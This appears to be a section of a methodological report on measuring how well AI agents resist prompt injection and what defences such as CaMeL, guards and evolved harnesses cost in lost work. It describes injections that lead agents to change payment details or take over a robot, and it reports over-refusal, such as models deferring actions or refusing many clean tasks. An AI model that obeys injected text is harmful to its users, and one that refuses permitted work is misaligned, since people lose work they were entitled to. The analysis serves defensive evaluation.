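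Whether an agent attempts an attacker's task can also depend on its ability. In the robot study, the average gap between the attempt rate and the ASR was only two percentage points, but this doesn't show that inability hardly mattered. When an injection posed as an urgent system order, the robot abandoned its task before exploring the kitchen, so it never found the second of the two objects it had been told to break. Both rates were 50%, even though the attack had completely taken over the robot. Lengthening the attacker's goal from two steps to four cut the average ASR from 63% to 15% for injections placed in what the robot observed. A robot that loses track of a long instruction never attempts the later steps, which can look like resistance when measured by attempt rate.

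If agents never read the attack, the tester can change the task so that they have to. In one of WASP's user tasks, the agent has to post a fixed comment on a problem report, which it can do without reading the description that contains the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) rewrites the task so that the right comment depends on the description. The new version tests resistance better, but it no longer measures how often an agent would encounter the attack in ordinary work.

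### Comparing like with like

Another approach is to compare models that complete about the same share of clean tasks. Three of the ten models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo in 2024 were close enough:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

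GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus differ by 2.4 points in benign utility, which can't plausibly explain why attacks succeeded four times as often against GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus must have resisted more of them, or at least held back more often. Its completion rate still fell by 14 points under attack.

Matching leaves few models to compare, and it accounts only for their ability to do the user's tasks. WASP's results show that an agent can complete those tasks and still be unable to carry out the attacker's goals.

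Counting only the tasks that each model completed without an attack allows every model to be kept, but it tests each model on a different set of tasks. Suppose an attack spoils 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, whichever model is working. A weak model that completes 20 tasks without an attack, all of them easy, loses 2 of them under attack, or 10%. A strong model that completes the same 20 tasks and 60 hard ones loses 2 + 30 = 32 of its 80, or 40%. The strong model's loss rate is four times as high only because its set includes hard tasks. Restricting the comparison to tasks that both models complete removes this bias, but it leaves only the easy ones.

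If a tester keeps only the tasks that an agent completed in a single clean run, its performance will also appear to drop under attack even when the attack has no effect, because some of those successes were luck. The tester should therefore use one set of clean runs to choose the tasks and another to measure the baseline.

Counting only the runs exposed to an attack can change a result just as much. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents against an attacker model, which did not request an injection in every run. Across all runs, the final trained agent's completion rate under attack was 23.85 points below its clean rate. Across only the runs with a requested injection, it was 31.88 points below. The larger figure is closer to the effect of an attack because it excludes runs in which the attacker requested no injection. But the attacker chose when to request one, so the runs with a request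 may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Agents that hold back too much

*Render Before Reading* reports an attack success rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. In the traces, the model often put off financial actions when the request left something unspecified. The researchers switched to a prompt telling the agent it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification, which reduced the inaction.

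That makes the attack test more informative, but it also changes the agent. Asking before an unclear payment may be what a user wants, and a company that keeps the default prompt will get the more cautious version, so it makes sense to report results for both. The tester's own instructions can also make an agent cautious. AgentDojo's original system prompt told every model not to make assumptions about missing values, and an additional prompt for two Claude Sonnet models told them to ask the user instead.

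Chang and colleagues note that some people would prefer an agent to shut down when it detects an attack, and argue that the share of attacks that fail already reflects this behaviour. That share does reflect it, but only runs without an attack can show whether the agent stops because of the attack.

Ordinary clean runs may not be enough either. Updating prices never requires the clerk's agent to touch a bank account number, so an agent that refuses every change of account number would pass the clean test and resist every attack that tries to make one. The Wajo evaluation includes control cases, in which the risky action is the right one, to catch this kind of over-refusal. A tester could likewise have the clerk openly ask for the change an attacker would want, with good evidence that the new account number is genuine. An agent that makes the change for the clerk is able and willing to do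 it, so its failure to do so for an attacker is much better evidence of resistance. An agent that refuses the clerk is too cautious, and one that tries and fails lacks the ability.

The controls add few runs, because the tester needs only one for each attacker's goal, not one for each pairing of a goal with a user task. AgentDojo would need 27 controls in addition to its 629 attacked runs. Some goals, such as sending the customer list to a stranger, have no legitimate version. The tester could replace these with a harmless task that has the same steps, such as emailing a public catalogue to a new address. That would test the agent's ability, but not whether it is too cautious with private data.

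### Do more capable models resist better?

Four studies compare capability with robustness across many models, and they disagree.

| Study | Capability measured by | Robustness measured by | More capable models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 2024 | Clean completion of its own tasks | ASR of one fixed attack | Easier to attack |
| Gray Swan competition, 2025 | Score on GPQA | Success of attacks carried over from other models | Slightly harder to attack, with many exceptions |
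| Gray Swan competition, 2026 | Score on GPQA | Successes per attempt | Slightly harder to attack, not significant |
| AgentPerturb, 2026 | General capability index | Relative loss under faults | Slightly more robust, not significant |

GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, so neither competition measured capability on the agents' own work.

The AgentDojo pattern is the clearest of the four. Across the ten models in Debenedetti and colleagues' published results, the correlation between benign utility and ASR is about 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Much of this is probably because weak models, such as Command R+, struggle to finish the attacker's task. The models also completed anywhere from 25% to 78% of clean tasks, so differences in basic ability could easily affect the result.

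The 2026 competition removed much of that difficulty. Participants added their text to the last part of a prepared conversation, so the agent did not have to find it. The harmful action was usually close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an important email as read. Under these conditions, being less capable does little to protect a model. The correlation between GPQA score and ASR was −0.31. With only 13 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so this result is compatible with no relation or a moderate one.

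Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but 8.5% of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. A year earlier, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues also found that robustness did not always track capability. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capabilities but very different robustness, while GPT-4.5 was far more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

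More reasoning during a task has not reliably substituted for such training. It improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's robustness marginally and o3-mini's hardly at all. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun of selected attacks, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

AgentPerturb tests agents with faults and has no attacker's goal for them to carry out, so an agent can't appear resistant just because it is incapable. Greater capability can only help, by making an agent more likely to notice a fault and work around it. Measuring loss relative to the clean score also adjusts for agents that score low without faults. The three models that Xu and colleagues list as most capable on a general index lost less than half as much on average as the other seven. But one of the three, Kimi-K3, had the lowest clean score on the APEX-Agents tasks, so the index was a poor guide even to how well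 it did those tasks without faults.

These results are compatible if capability has two opposing effects. A more capable agent may be better at recognising that instructions in a price list should not be followed, and it is certainly better at carrying out instructions it accepts. The second effect dominates when the attacker's goals are hard and the models are weak. When the goals are easy, the results depend mostly on training, which differs between developers.

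A newer model from the same developer can be much more robust. In the rerun, the selected attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and against Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. The comparison favours the newer model, though, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

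## Judging a defence by attacks stopped and work lost

A company can put a defence around the model it has instead of waiting for a more robust one. The defence might screen the documents the agent reads, check each tool call before it runs, or limit the tools available for each job. Any of these can also stop legitimate work, so a tester has to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the defence.

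The tester uses clean runs, which contain no attacks, to measure how much work is lost because of the defence. Attacked runs show how many attacks the defence stops and how much of the user's work still gets done. The tester then repeats the attacked runs with adaptive attacks, which are developed against the defended agent, because the defence may recognise only familiar texts. Stronger attacks can reduce the defence's benefit without changing the amount of work lost on clean runs.

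Leaving out one of these measurements can hide a serious fault. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attacked runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, used it to test published defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. These are some of their results:

| Defence | Clean tasks completed, of 60 | Attacked tasks completed, of 560 | Successful attacks, of 560 |
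|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 202 | 282 |
| Repeating the user's request | 25 | 211 | 177 |
| ActGuard | 26 | 147 | 14 |
| AgentWatcher | 23 | 53 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AgentWatcher stopped every attack, and the agent completed only four fewer clean tasks with it than without a defence. Under attack, however, the agent completed 53 tasks with AgentWatcher and 202 without a defence. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company's work would do better against the defended agent.

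### Twelve attacks stopped, ten tasks lost

*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tested guards for a small security model on 32 AgentDojo tasks. The agent did each task once without an attack and once with each of two fixed attacks. The fast guard scores evidence and proposed actions without generating text. The slower guard uses the same model but generates its answer.

| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Clean tasks completed, of 32 | Balanced accuracy |
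|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 | 73.4 |
| Fast | 4 | 13 | 67.2 |
| Slower | 2 | 22 | 82.8 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of clean completion and resistance to attack. The agent with the fast guard scores lower on it than the unguarded agent, because the guard lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 19 percentage points but clean completion by 31, and the two measures count equally. The guarded agent would rank higher if resistance had more than 62.5% of the weight.

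A company can choose the weights by estimating costs. Let *q* be the share of runs that someone attacks, and let *H* be the cost of a successful attack, measured in lost tasks. Ignoring tasks lost during attacks, the fast guard is worth having if

*H* > (10/32) / (12/64) × (1 − *q*)/*q* = 1.67 × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

Balanced accuracy gives the same ranking as assuming that half of all runs are attacked and that a successful attack does only as much harm as one lost task. Neither assumption fits the purchasing clerk's work. If one price list in a thousand is hostile, the guard is justified only if a successful attack does more harm than about 1,700 lost tasks. At five minutes of the clerk's time per task, that is about 140 hours of work. A large payment to a fraudster could easily cost the company more than that, and it might never recover the money. The clerk can do a blocked update by hand, so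 accepting the lost work is reasonable when an attack could do this much harm.

The fast mode would still be a poor choice here, because the slower guard stopped more attacks and lost only one clean task. However, the slower guard took 568 milliseconds per decision on R-Judge, the test of labelling stored traces, compared with 81 for the fast mode. Using a different model may also work better than adding a guard. A larger model in the same series completed 28 of the 32 clean tasks and resisted all 64 attacks without a guard, though it had more room to reason.

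All these figures come from two fixed attacks. A third guard, which searched for set patterns of text, blocked both attacks every time, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without it. An attacker who can change the wording could probably evade such a guard.

### When there is little left to stop

Shaw compared defences on GPT-5.6-terra, a frontier model, using the corrected harness. One defence, a language-model judge, compared each proposed tool call with the user's request. Another, the capability router, classified the user's request by type of task and gave the agent only the tools for that type.

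| Defence | Attack success rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% (1 of 43) | 7.7% (4 of 52) |
| Language-model judge | 2.3% (1 of 43) | 11.5% (6 of 52) |
| Capability router | 0% (0 of 43) | 5.8% (3 of 52) |

The judge did not improve security and apparently prevented some legitimate work. The agent with no defence had four "false rejections", but these were ordinary failures, since it had no defence that could wrongly block anything. The judge added only two more. It also blocked 6% of legitimate tool calls, which is better evidence that it was too strict.

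The router's advantage is one attack and one task, and Shaw warns that calling any of these defences the best would mean mistaking noise for a real difference. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, distinguishing 2.3% from zero would take more than 300 attacks per defence. Testing a robust model with a short list of static attacks reveals little about a defence's security, because the defence has almost nothing to stop. Stronger attacks could show whether it helps.

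### One threshold is not enough

Many guards give each item a suspicion score and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. One trade-off curve plots the share of attacks blocked against the share of harmless items blocked at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that the guard scores a random attack higher than a random harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

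In a separate test, Mayoral-Vilches gave the fast guard 165 documents containing attacks and 70 harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.998, so it ranked almost every attack above almost every harmless document. Yet at the threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance, it blocked few attacks:

| Threshold | Attacks blocked, of 165 | Harmless documents blocked, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 46 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 88 | 0 |

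The guard looks nearly useless at a threshold of 0.5 but nearly perfect when judged by AUC. The lower thresholds seem better, but Mayoral-Vilches tried them only after the main run, so they would need testing on new documents. Although the guard blocked none of the 70 harmless documents, it could still block about 5% of the harmless documents the clerk receives.

A threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. With a larger model in both roles, the guard blocked 145 of the 165 attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Unneeded tool requests fell from 11 to 3, but completed tasks fell from 154 to 17, because the guard stopped the agent from answering whenever it flagged a document. A curve showing only blocked documents would look excellent despite this loss, so for an agent the tester should also plot completed tasks against successful attacks.

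Shaw similarly argues that comparing judges at their default thresholds mostly measures where each developer set the threshold, so a company should first decide how many false alarms it can tolerate. That limit should apply to whole tasks. If a judge has an independent 6% chance of wrongly blocking each call, a task with five calls has a 27% chance of at least one interruption. Shaw's judge had an AUC of 0.63 over 367 decisions, but only one concerned an attack, so the figure mainly reflects how the judge scored that call.

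The curve also depends on the attacks used to measure it. An attacker who learns to write less suspicious text lowers the share of attacks blocked at every threshold, without reducing false alarms. PIGuard blocked fewer attacks after Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. Sometimes no available setting is good enough. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes checks on screenshots for agents that operate a computer. Narrow checks missed attacks, broad ones blocked too much work, and one attack got past even a strict setting that raised many false alarms.

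### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL restricts what an agent can do, without trying to recognise attacks. Edoardo Debenedetti, AgentDojo's first author, introduced it in 2025 with other colleagues. A planning model reads only trusted material, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program that fixes which tool calls the agent can make. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from outside material. Text planted in the price list could still make the second model report a wrong price, but it could not add a step that changes the bank account number. Developers can also add policies that restrict where data can go.

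Because of this design, CaMeL stops attacks that need a new action, however persuasive they are, but it also fails at legitimate tasks whose next step depends on something the agent must read first.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. The agent completed 29 of 97 clean tasks with CaMeL and 59 with the rival. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, also measured an ASR of zero for CaMeL on AgentDojo, but the drop in task completion varied greatly with the model. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, CaMeL lowered completion from 58.6% to 37.9% and the ASR from 62.1% to zero. With GLM-5.2, it lowered completion from 79.3% to 33.1% with no measurable benefit, because the ASR was already zero without it.

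How a defence is installed can also affect how much work is lost. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out. A researcher who installs CaMeL without adding it would blame the defence for failures that better tool descriptions could prevent.

CaMeL's protection also depends on which inputs it treats as trusted. In Li, Ma and colleagues' tests on DTap, indirect attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time with CaMeL and 40.4% without a defence. One possible reason is that DTap includes attacks in tool descriptions, which the planning model treats as trusted. Another is that many of the harmful actions in DTap use tools the task already needs.

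### Multi-CaMeL

A further gap appears when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the first agent can copy outside text into its message to the second, which then treats the text as its user's instructions. The paper's remedy, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and stops a message from containing anything derived from a tool's output.

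To test it, they built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks for each model and set-up, with these success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
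| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for almost all of the improvement. The two CaMeL set-ups differ by about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. Every one of those attacks used the gap that Multi-CaMeL closes, which is better evidence for the design than the size of the difference.

The attacks were static, so the zeros alone don't show how Multi-CaMeL would fare against an adaptive attacker. The separation of channels should hold however an attack is worded, provided the software enforces it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software inherits a flaw from CaMeL and can miss some indirect influences of outside data. They also tested without data policies, so nothing in the set-up would have stopped a false price.

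The researchers measured lost work mainly on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. They excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, for example because the requested data did not exist, which left 112. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The researchers call the extra loss modest, which is fair for a company that already uses CaMeL. A company with no defence can expect Multi-CaMeL to lower task success by the full 24.8 points, or about 14 with the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

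The agents did not notice some failures. When one agent could not find data for the requested period, it sometimes returned data for a nearby period, and the coordinator's fixed program continued. In the clerk's case, a defence could prevent a fraud and still let last year's prices into the database.

Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 clean tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect it refused because it recognised a security benchmark, and report its results with and without the refusals. But it completed 67 of the 97 tasks without CaMeL, so many of the refusals probably happened with CaMeL in use. If CaMeL makes the model more likely to refuse, leaving out the refusals would understate how much work is lost by using CaMeL.

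### Tuning a defence to its test

Developers who repeatedly adjust a defence on one benchmark may exploit that benchmark's peculiarities. Li, Wen and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, and that the outside material in them rarely contains helpful instructions. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan, or by ignoring every instruction it finds. AgentDyn's tasks all require the agent to replan and to follow some legitimate outside instruction, such as a request to log in before paying.

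Li, Ma and colleagues used both benchmarks to test a defence that software had designed. In their system, EvoSafeHarness, a language model writes a safety policy and the code to enforce it, studies the failures and tries again. They ran this search on part of AgentDojo, scored the result on tasks they had held back, and then moved it unchanged to AgentDyn. The table gives averages over three models:

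| Defence | AgentDojo completion | AgentDyn completion | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 73.3% | 27.4% | 12.8% |
| DRIFT | 74.6% | 38.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Progent | 75.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| CaMeL | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 82.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, DRIFT and Progent appeared to stop most attacks without reducing the agent's useful work. On AgentDyn they still stopped most attacks, but Progent also stopped almost all of the agent's useful work, and DRIFT stopped nearly half. Anyone who checked only the attack success rate on AgentDyn would have concluded that both defences worked well there too.

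EvoSafeHarness kept its completion rate, and an experiment suggests that a separate reviewer used during the search helped. The reviewer never sees the test tasks, and it rejects rules tied to incidental details such as a particular file name. When Li, Ma and colleagues repeated three searches on DTap without the reviewer, the resulting defences scored at least as well on the tasks used for the search. On held-back tasks, however, their scores, measured as completion minus ASR, were 19.5 points lower on average.

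*Evolution Under Fire* has a weaker test of this kind. Wang, Liu and colleagues also evolved a defence automatically, and it cut successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 282 to 17 of 560 without reducing task completion. But they searched for the defence on AgentDyn and report results for all of its tasks, so they probably scored it on tasks the search had already used. They then applied the same defence to Qwen3.5-35B, and successful attacks fell from 180 to 5. This shows that the defence works with another model, but not on unfamiliar tasks.

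Their results for other people's defences also call for caution. With Qwen3.5-35B, Progent appeared to raise the number of successful attacks from 180 to 510 out of 560, whereas Li, Ma and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 2.9% for Progent on the same benchmark with other models. Progent may interact badly with Qwen, or it may have been installed incorrectly. Someone would have to read the traces to find out.

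Held-back tasks do not guarantee new attacks. AgentDyn's default attack is the same stock text as AgentDojo's, so a defence tuned to that text could pass on both. Li, Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attacker only on a third benchmark, against a defence they had evolved on that benchmark. The attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% when the attacker had up to 16 attempts per task. That defence held up fairly well, but the zeros on AgentDojo and AgentDyn come from tests without an adaptive attacker.

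## Comparing models across tests and reporting the result

A company choosing between two agents will often find several published scores for each, from tests with different tasks, attackers and harnesses. It needs to know whether the same agent scores as safer across the tests, and whether a gap between two scores is bigger than chance or a change of harness could produce.

### What 40 benchmarks measure

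*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a May 2026 survey by Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues, covers 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 24 measure only safety, 12 report safety and utility separately, three combine them in a joint score, and one tests for over-refusal.

None of the 40 benchmarks is devoted mainly to robustness, although seven touch on it. Li, Fung and colleagues use "robustness" to cover problems such as acting on made-up information, letting one error spread through later steps, or behaving differently when a request is reworded. They count injection as a separate risk, with five benchmarks, including AgentDojo. The count would also exclude a test that records only how much work an agent loses to faults, because they included only benchmarks that measure safety explicitly.

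Twelve of the benchmarks use the attack success rate (ASR) or a close variant as their main measure, while others use harm scores or misalignment rates. Only two weight harms by severity. The definition of attack success also varies. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) points out that Agent Security Bench, one of these benchmarks, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. Between 5% and 28% of its recorded successes include a refusal. The paper adds a "committed" ASR, which counts only runs in which the agent never refuses. The original rule still makes sense if the tool call does the damage by itself.

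### Twelve models on four tests

Li, Fung and colleagues also compared 12 models on four of the benchmarks. They used 50 of AgentHarm's harmful requests. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target by breaking a rule, each in two versions. The other two benchmarks test injection. They used 50 InjecAgent cases with the reinforced instruction, and 50 attacked runs from each of five AgentDojo environments. These are the published scores for eight of the models, where a higher score is less safe:

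| Model | AgentHarm | ODCV-Bench | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 25% | 0% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 30% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 39% | 0% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 67% | 2% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 16% | 42% | 92% |

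To measure how far the four rankings agree, they used Kendall's *W*. The calculation ranks the models on each test and adds up each model's ranks. If the tests agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals bunch together. For *m* tests and *n* models, with *D* as the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average,

*W* = 12*D* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

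*W* is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model's ranks add up to the same total. For the 11 models with complete results, *W* was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory findings about safety.

Some disagreement is expected because refusing harmful requests and resisting injections are different abilities. The tests also can't separate all the models. Ten of the 11 tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that test adds almost nothing to the ranking. On AgentHarm, the gap between 4% and 6% is one request out of 50.

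The AgentDojo column is harder to explain. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack in one test and apparently none in the other.

### A scale that may be reversed

Li, Fung and colleagues ran AgentDojo in Inspect and calculated the attack success rate (ASR) as one minus the "security" score. This is correct if "security" is the share of runs in which the attack failed. If it is the share in which the attack succeeded, the reported ASRs are inverted, and 100% means that no attack worked.

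"Security" refers to the attacker's success in the original AgentDojo, but to the agent's resistance in the Inspect documentation for the same benchmark. Invariant Labs, a company that worked on AgentDojo, and *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence, both use the original meaning. The Inspect documentation is itself ambiguous, because it adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, and a high score on that measure is bad.

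Several results fit a reversed scale better:

- In Inspect's own published results with this attack, the ASR was 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than Claude Opus 4.6.
- Reflection ran AgentDojo's stock attack in its own harness and measured an ASR of 0.1% for GLM-5.3, 0.0% for Kimi K3 and 32.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. In the survey's table, slightly older GLM and Kimi models look far more vulnerable than GPT-OSS-120B.
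- *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used AgentDojo's tasks and found Grok-4 the most vulnerable of three models, at 76.8%. Grok 4.20 is the safest in the survey's table.

Three models scored 100%, which is also suspicious because even an agent that tries to obey every injection should sometimes fail to finish the job. If such an agent had a 95% chance of achieving each goal, and the runs were independent, it would achieve at least 249 out of 250 goals less than once in 20,000 tests.

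Other evidence is less clear. Recent models can do badly on AgentDojo's tasks, at least when the attacks and harness are different. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, attacks on these tasks succeeded against GPT-5.5 50.7% of the time. In one group of tasks on the DTap platform, Chen and colleagues measured indirect attack success rates of 58.1% and 59.1% for GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, but only 9.5% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On SkillSafetyBench, Jin and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 36.7% of the runs in which GPT-5.4 completed the user's task, and in 24.2% of such runs for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 is therefore vulnerable to some attacks. None of these rates is close to 100%, but they come from different tests.

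Li, Fung and colleagues considered whether the 100% scores were an artefact. They argue that the scores show real vulnerability, because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and because models rank similarly across AgentDojo's main environments. But the similar rankings don't rule out a reversed scale, because the scale would be reversed in every environment and the rankings would agree just as well.

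The survey's main finding depends heavily on the direction of the scale. Unrelated rankings on four tests would give a *W* of 0.25 on average, so 0.10 is unusually low, which can happen when one ranking runs against the others. The strongest rank correlation between any two tests was negative (−0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench), and reversing the AgentDojo column would make it positive.

Recalculating *W* from the rounded scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives 0.19 for the table as published. This probably differs from 0.10 because so many models tie and there are several ways to treat ties. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises *W* to 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), which would change the conclusion from no detectable agreement to moderate agreement. Much of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests. The agreement among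 the other ten could still be due to chance.

This is good reason to doubt the AgentDojo column, but it doesn't prove an error. Checking Inspect's scoring code and a few full run logs would settle it, but Li, Fung and colleagues released only score summaries, without the logs, which take up about 700 MB. Someone could also run an agent that does nothing through the same calculation. Its ASR must be 0%, so a result of 100% would mean the scale is reversed. Until someone checks, the survey is weak evidence that safety rankings disagree, and it is too doubtful to cite as evidence that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 obeys every injection.

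### The same benchmark in different harnesses

GPT-4o's ASR on AgentDojo was 47.7% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in the Inspect version. The margins of error are needed to judge whether chance could explain the gap. *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints the original result with a margin of ±3.90 points, and the Inspect documentation gives ±1.5 points for its own.

These two margins do not mean the same thing. The standard error of a rate *p* measured over *n* independent runs is

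√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. For the original 629 runs, the standard error is 2.0 points, so 3.90 is the margin of a 95% interval. The Inspect figure of 1.5 matches a single standard error over roughly 950 runs, and the 95% margin would be about 3.0. The gap of 16.3 points is still more than six times its own standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

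The office environment accounts for a larger share of runs in the newer version, which could explain part of the gap if office attacks succeed less often. In *Kairos* (2026), an undefended GPT-4.1 agent has an ASR of 21.4% in travel, 35.0% in the office, 43.1% in banking and 88.6% in Slack. The average of these rates is 42.8% when weighted by the original mix of runs and 40.2% when weighted by the newer mix. If GPT-4o followed a similar pattern, the change in mix would explain only two or three of the 16 points. The rest would have to come from the changed tasks and goals within each environment, or from the harness.

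For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ASR was 7.3% on the leaderboard and 8.5% in Inspect, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's ASR was therefore 6.5 times Claude's on the leaderboard but 3.7 times Claude's in Inspect. The change between versions affected the two models so differently that no single factor can convert one version's scores into the other's.

Researchers can also get different averages from the same runs. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), attacks on a small Qwen model succeeded in 25 of 105 Slack runs, 12 of 144 banking runs, 8 of 140 travel runs and none of 560 office runs. Counting every run equally gives a success rate of 4.7% (45 of 949), while averaging the four environments' rates gives 9.5%. *Kairos* counts each environment equally, and *SPA* weights each by its number of attacked runs.

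A short passage in the harness's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Reflection's harness, Mirror, includes a policy telling the agent to treat tool results as data and to ignore any instructions in them. Reflection tested 11 models with and without it:

| Model | ASR without the policy | ASR with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
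| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |

Inkling 1T is easier to attack than GPT-OSS-120B without the policy, but harder to attack with it. The attack was a single fixed text, so the policy might do much less against an attacker who writes an attack to get around it. Even so, if one company's model were tested with such a policy and another's without it, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the policy.

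Less visible settings can also affect scores. Mirror cuts tool results to 2,000 characters, which could remove an attack placed late in a long document. Reflection says its scores are not directly comparable with public AgentDojo results, although it kept the benchmark's tasks, tools, attack and graders.

### Two institutes, two environments

The Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes designed their joint test of June 2026 to use different harnesses. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 tasks without an attacker, such as preparing for new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. The institutes agreed on the scenarios, the agent's main features and the scoring criteria. Each then built its own environment and ran all the scenarios in it.

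A language model played the user in both environments. In the Korean version, the agent had a tool for asking the user questions, while in the Singaporean version, the software alternated between the agent and the user. An agent that seldom asks questions might therefore learn less in the Korean version and make different mistakes.

If an agent leaks the same data in both environments, the leak is unlikely to be a quirk of either one. If it leaks in only one, the testers know the environment matters but not which part of it, because the two differ in several ways. To find the cause, they would have to change one feature at a time, such as how the agent contacts the user. Baek and colleagues kept the differences so they could observe the same problem under varied conditions.

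The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Some safety criteria apply only if the agent gets far enough in the task. For example, an agent can't leak health information in an email it never sends. The institutes marked such criteria "NA" and left them out of the safety percentage. Suppose a task has eight safety criteria. An agent that finishes the task and meets seven of them scores 88%. If another agent gives up so early that six criteria don't apply, it scores 100% by meeting the other two. The institutes therefore also tracked how often each agent's criteria were marked "NA", to show how much of the risk was actually tested.

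Reading the traces also revealed problems with the tests. Sometimes the simulated user and the agent swapped roles, and sometimes the model acting as judge misread a criterion. An institute working alone could mistake these faults for the agent's behaviour.

### How much chance can explain

In Shaw's corrected harness, one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-terra, an ASR of 2.3%. The simple formula above gives a 95% interval from −2.2% to 6.8%, but a rate can't be negative. The formula works badly when successes are rare or the sample is small.

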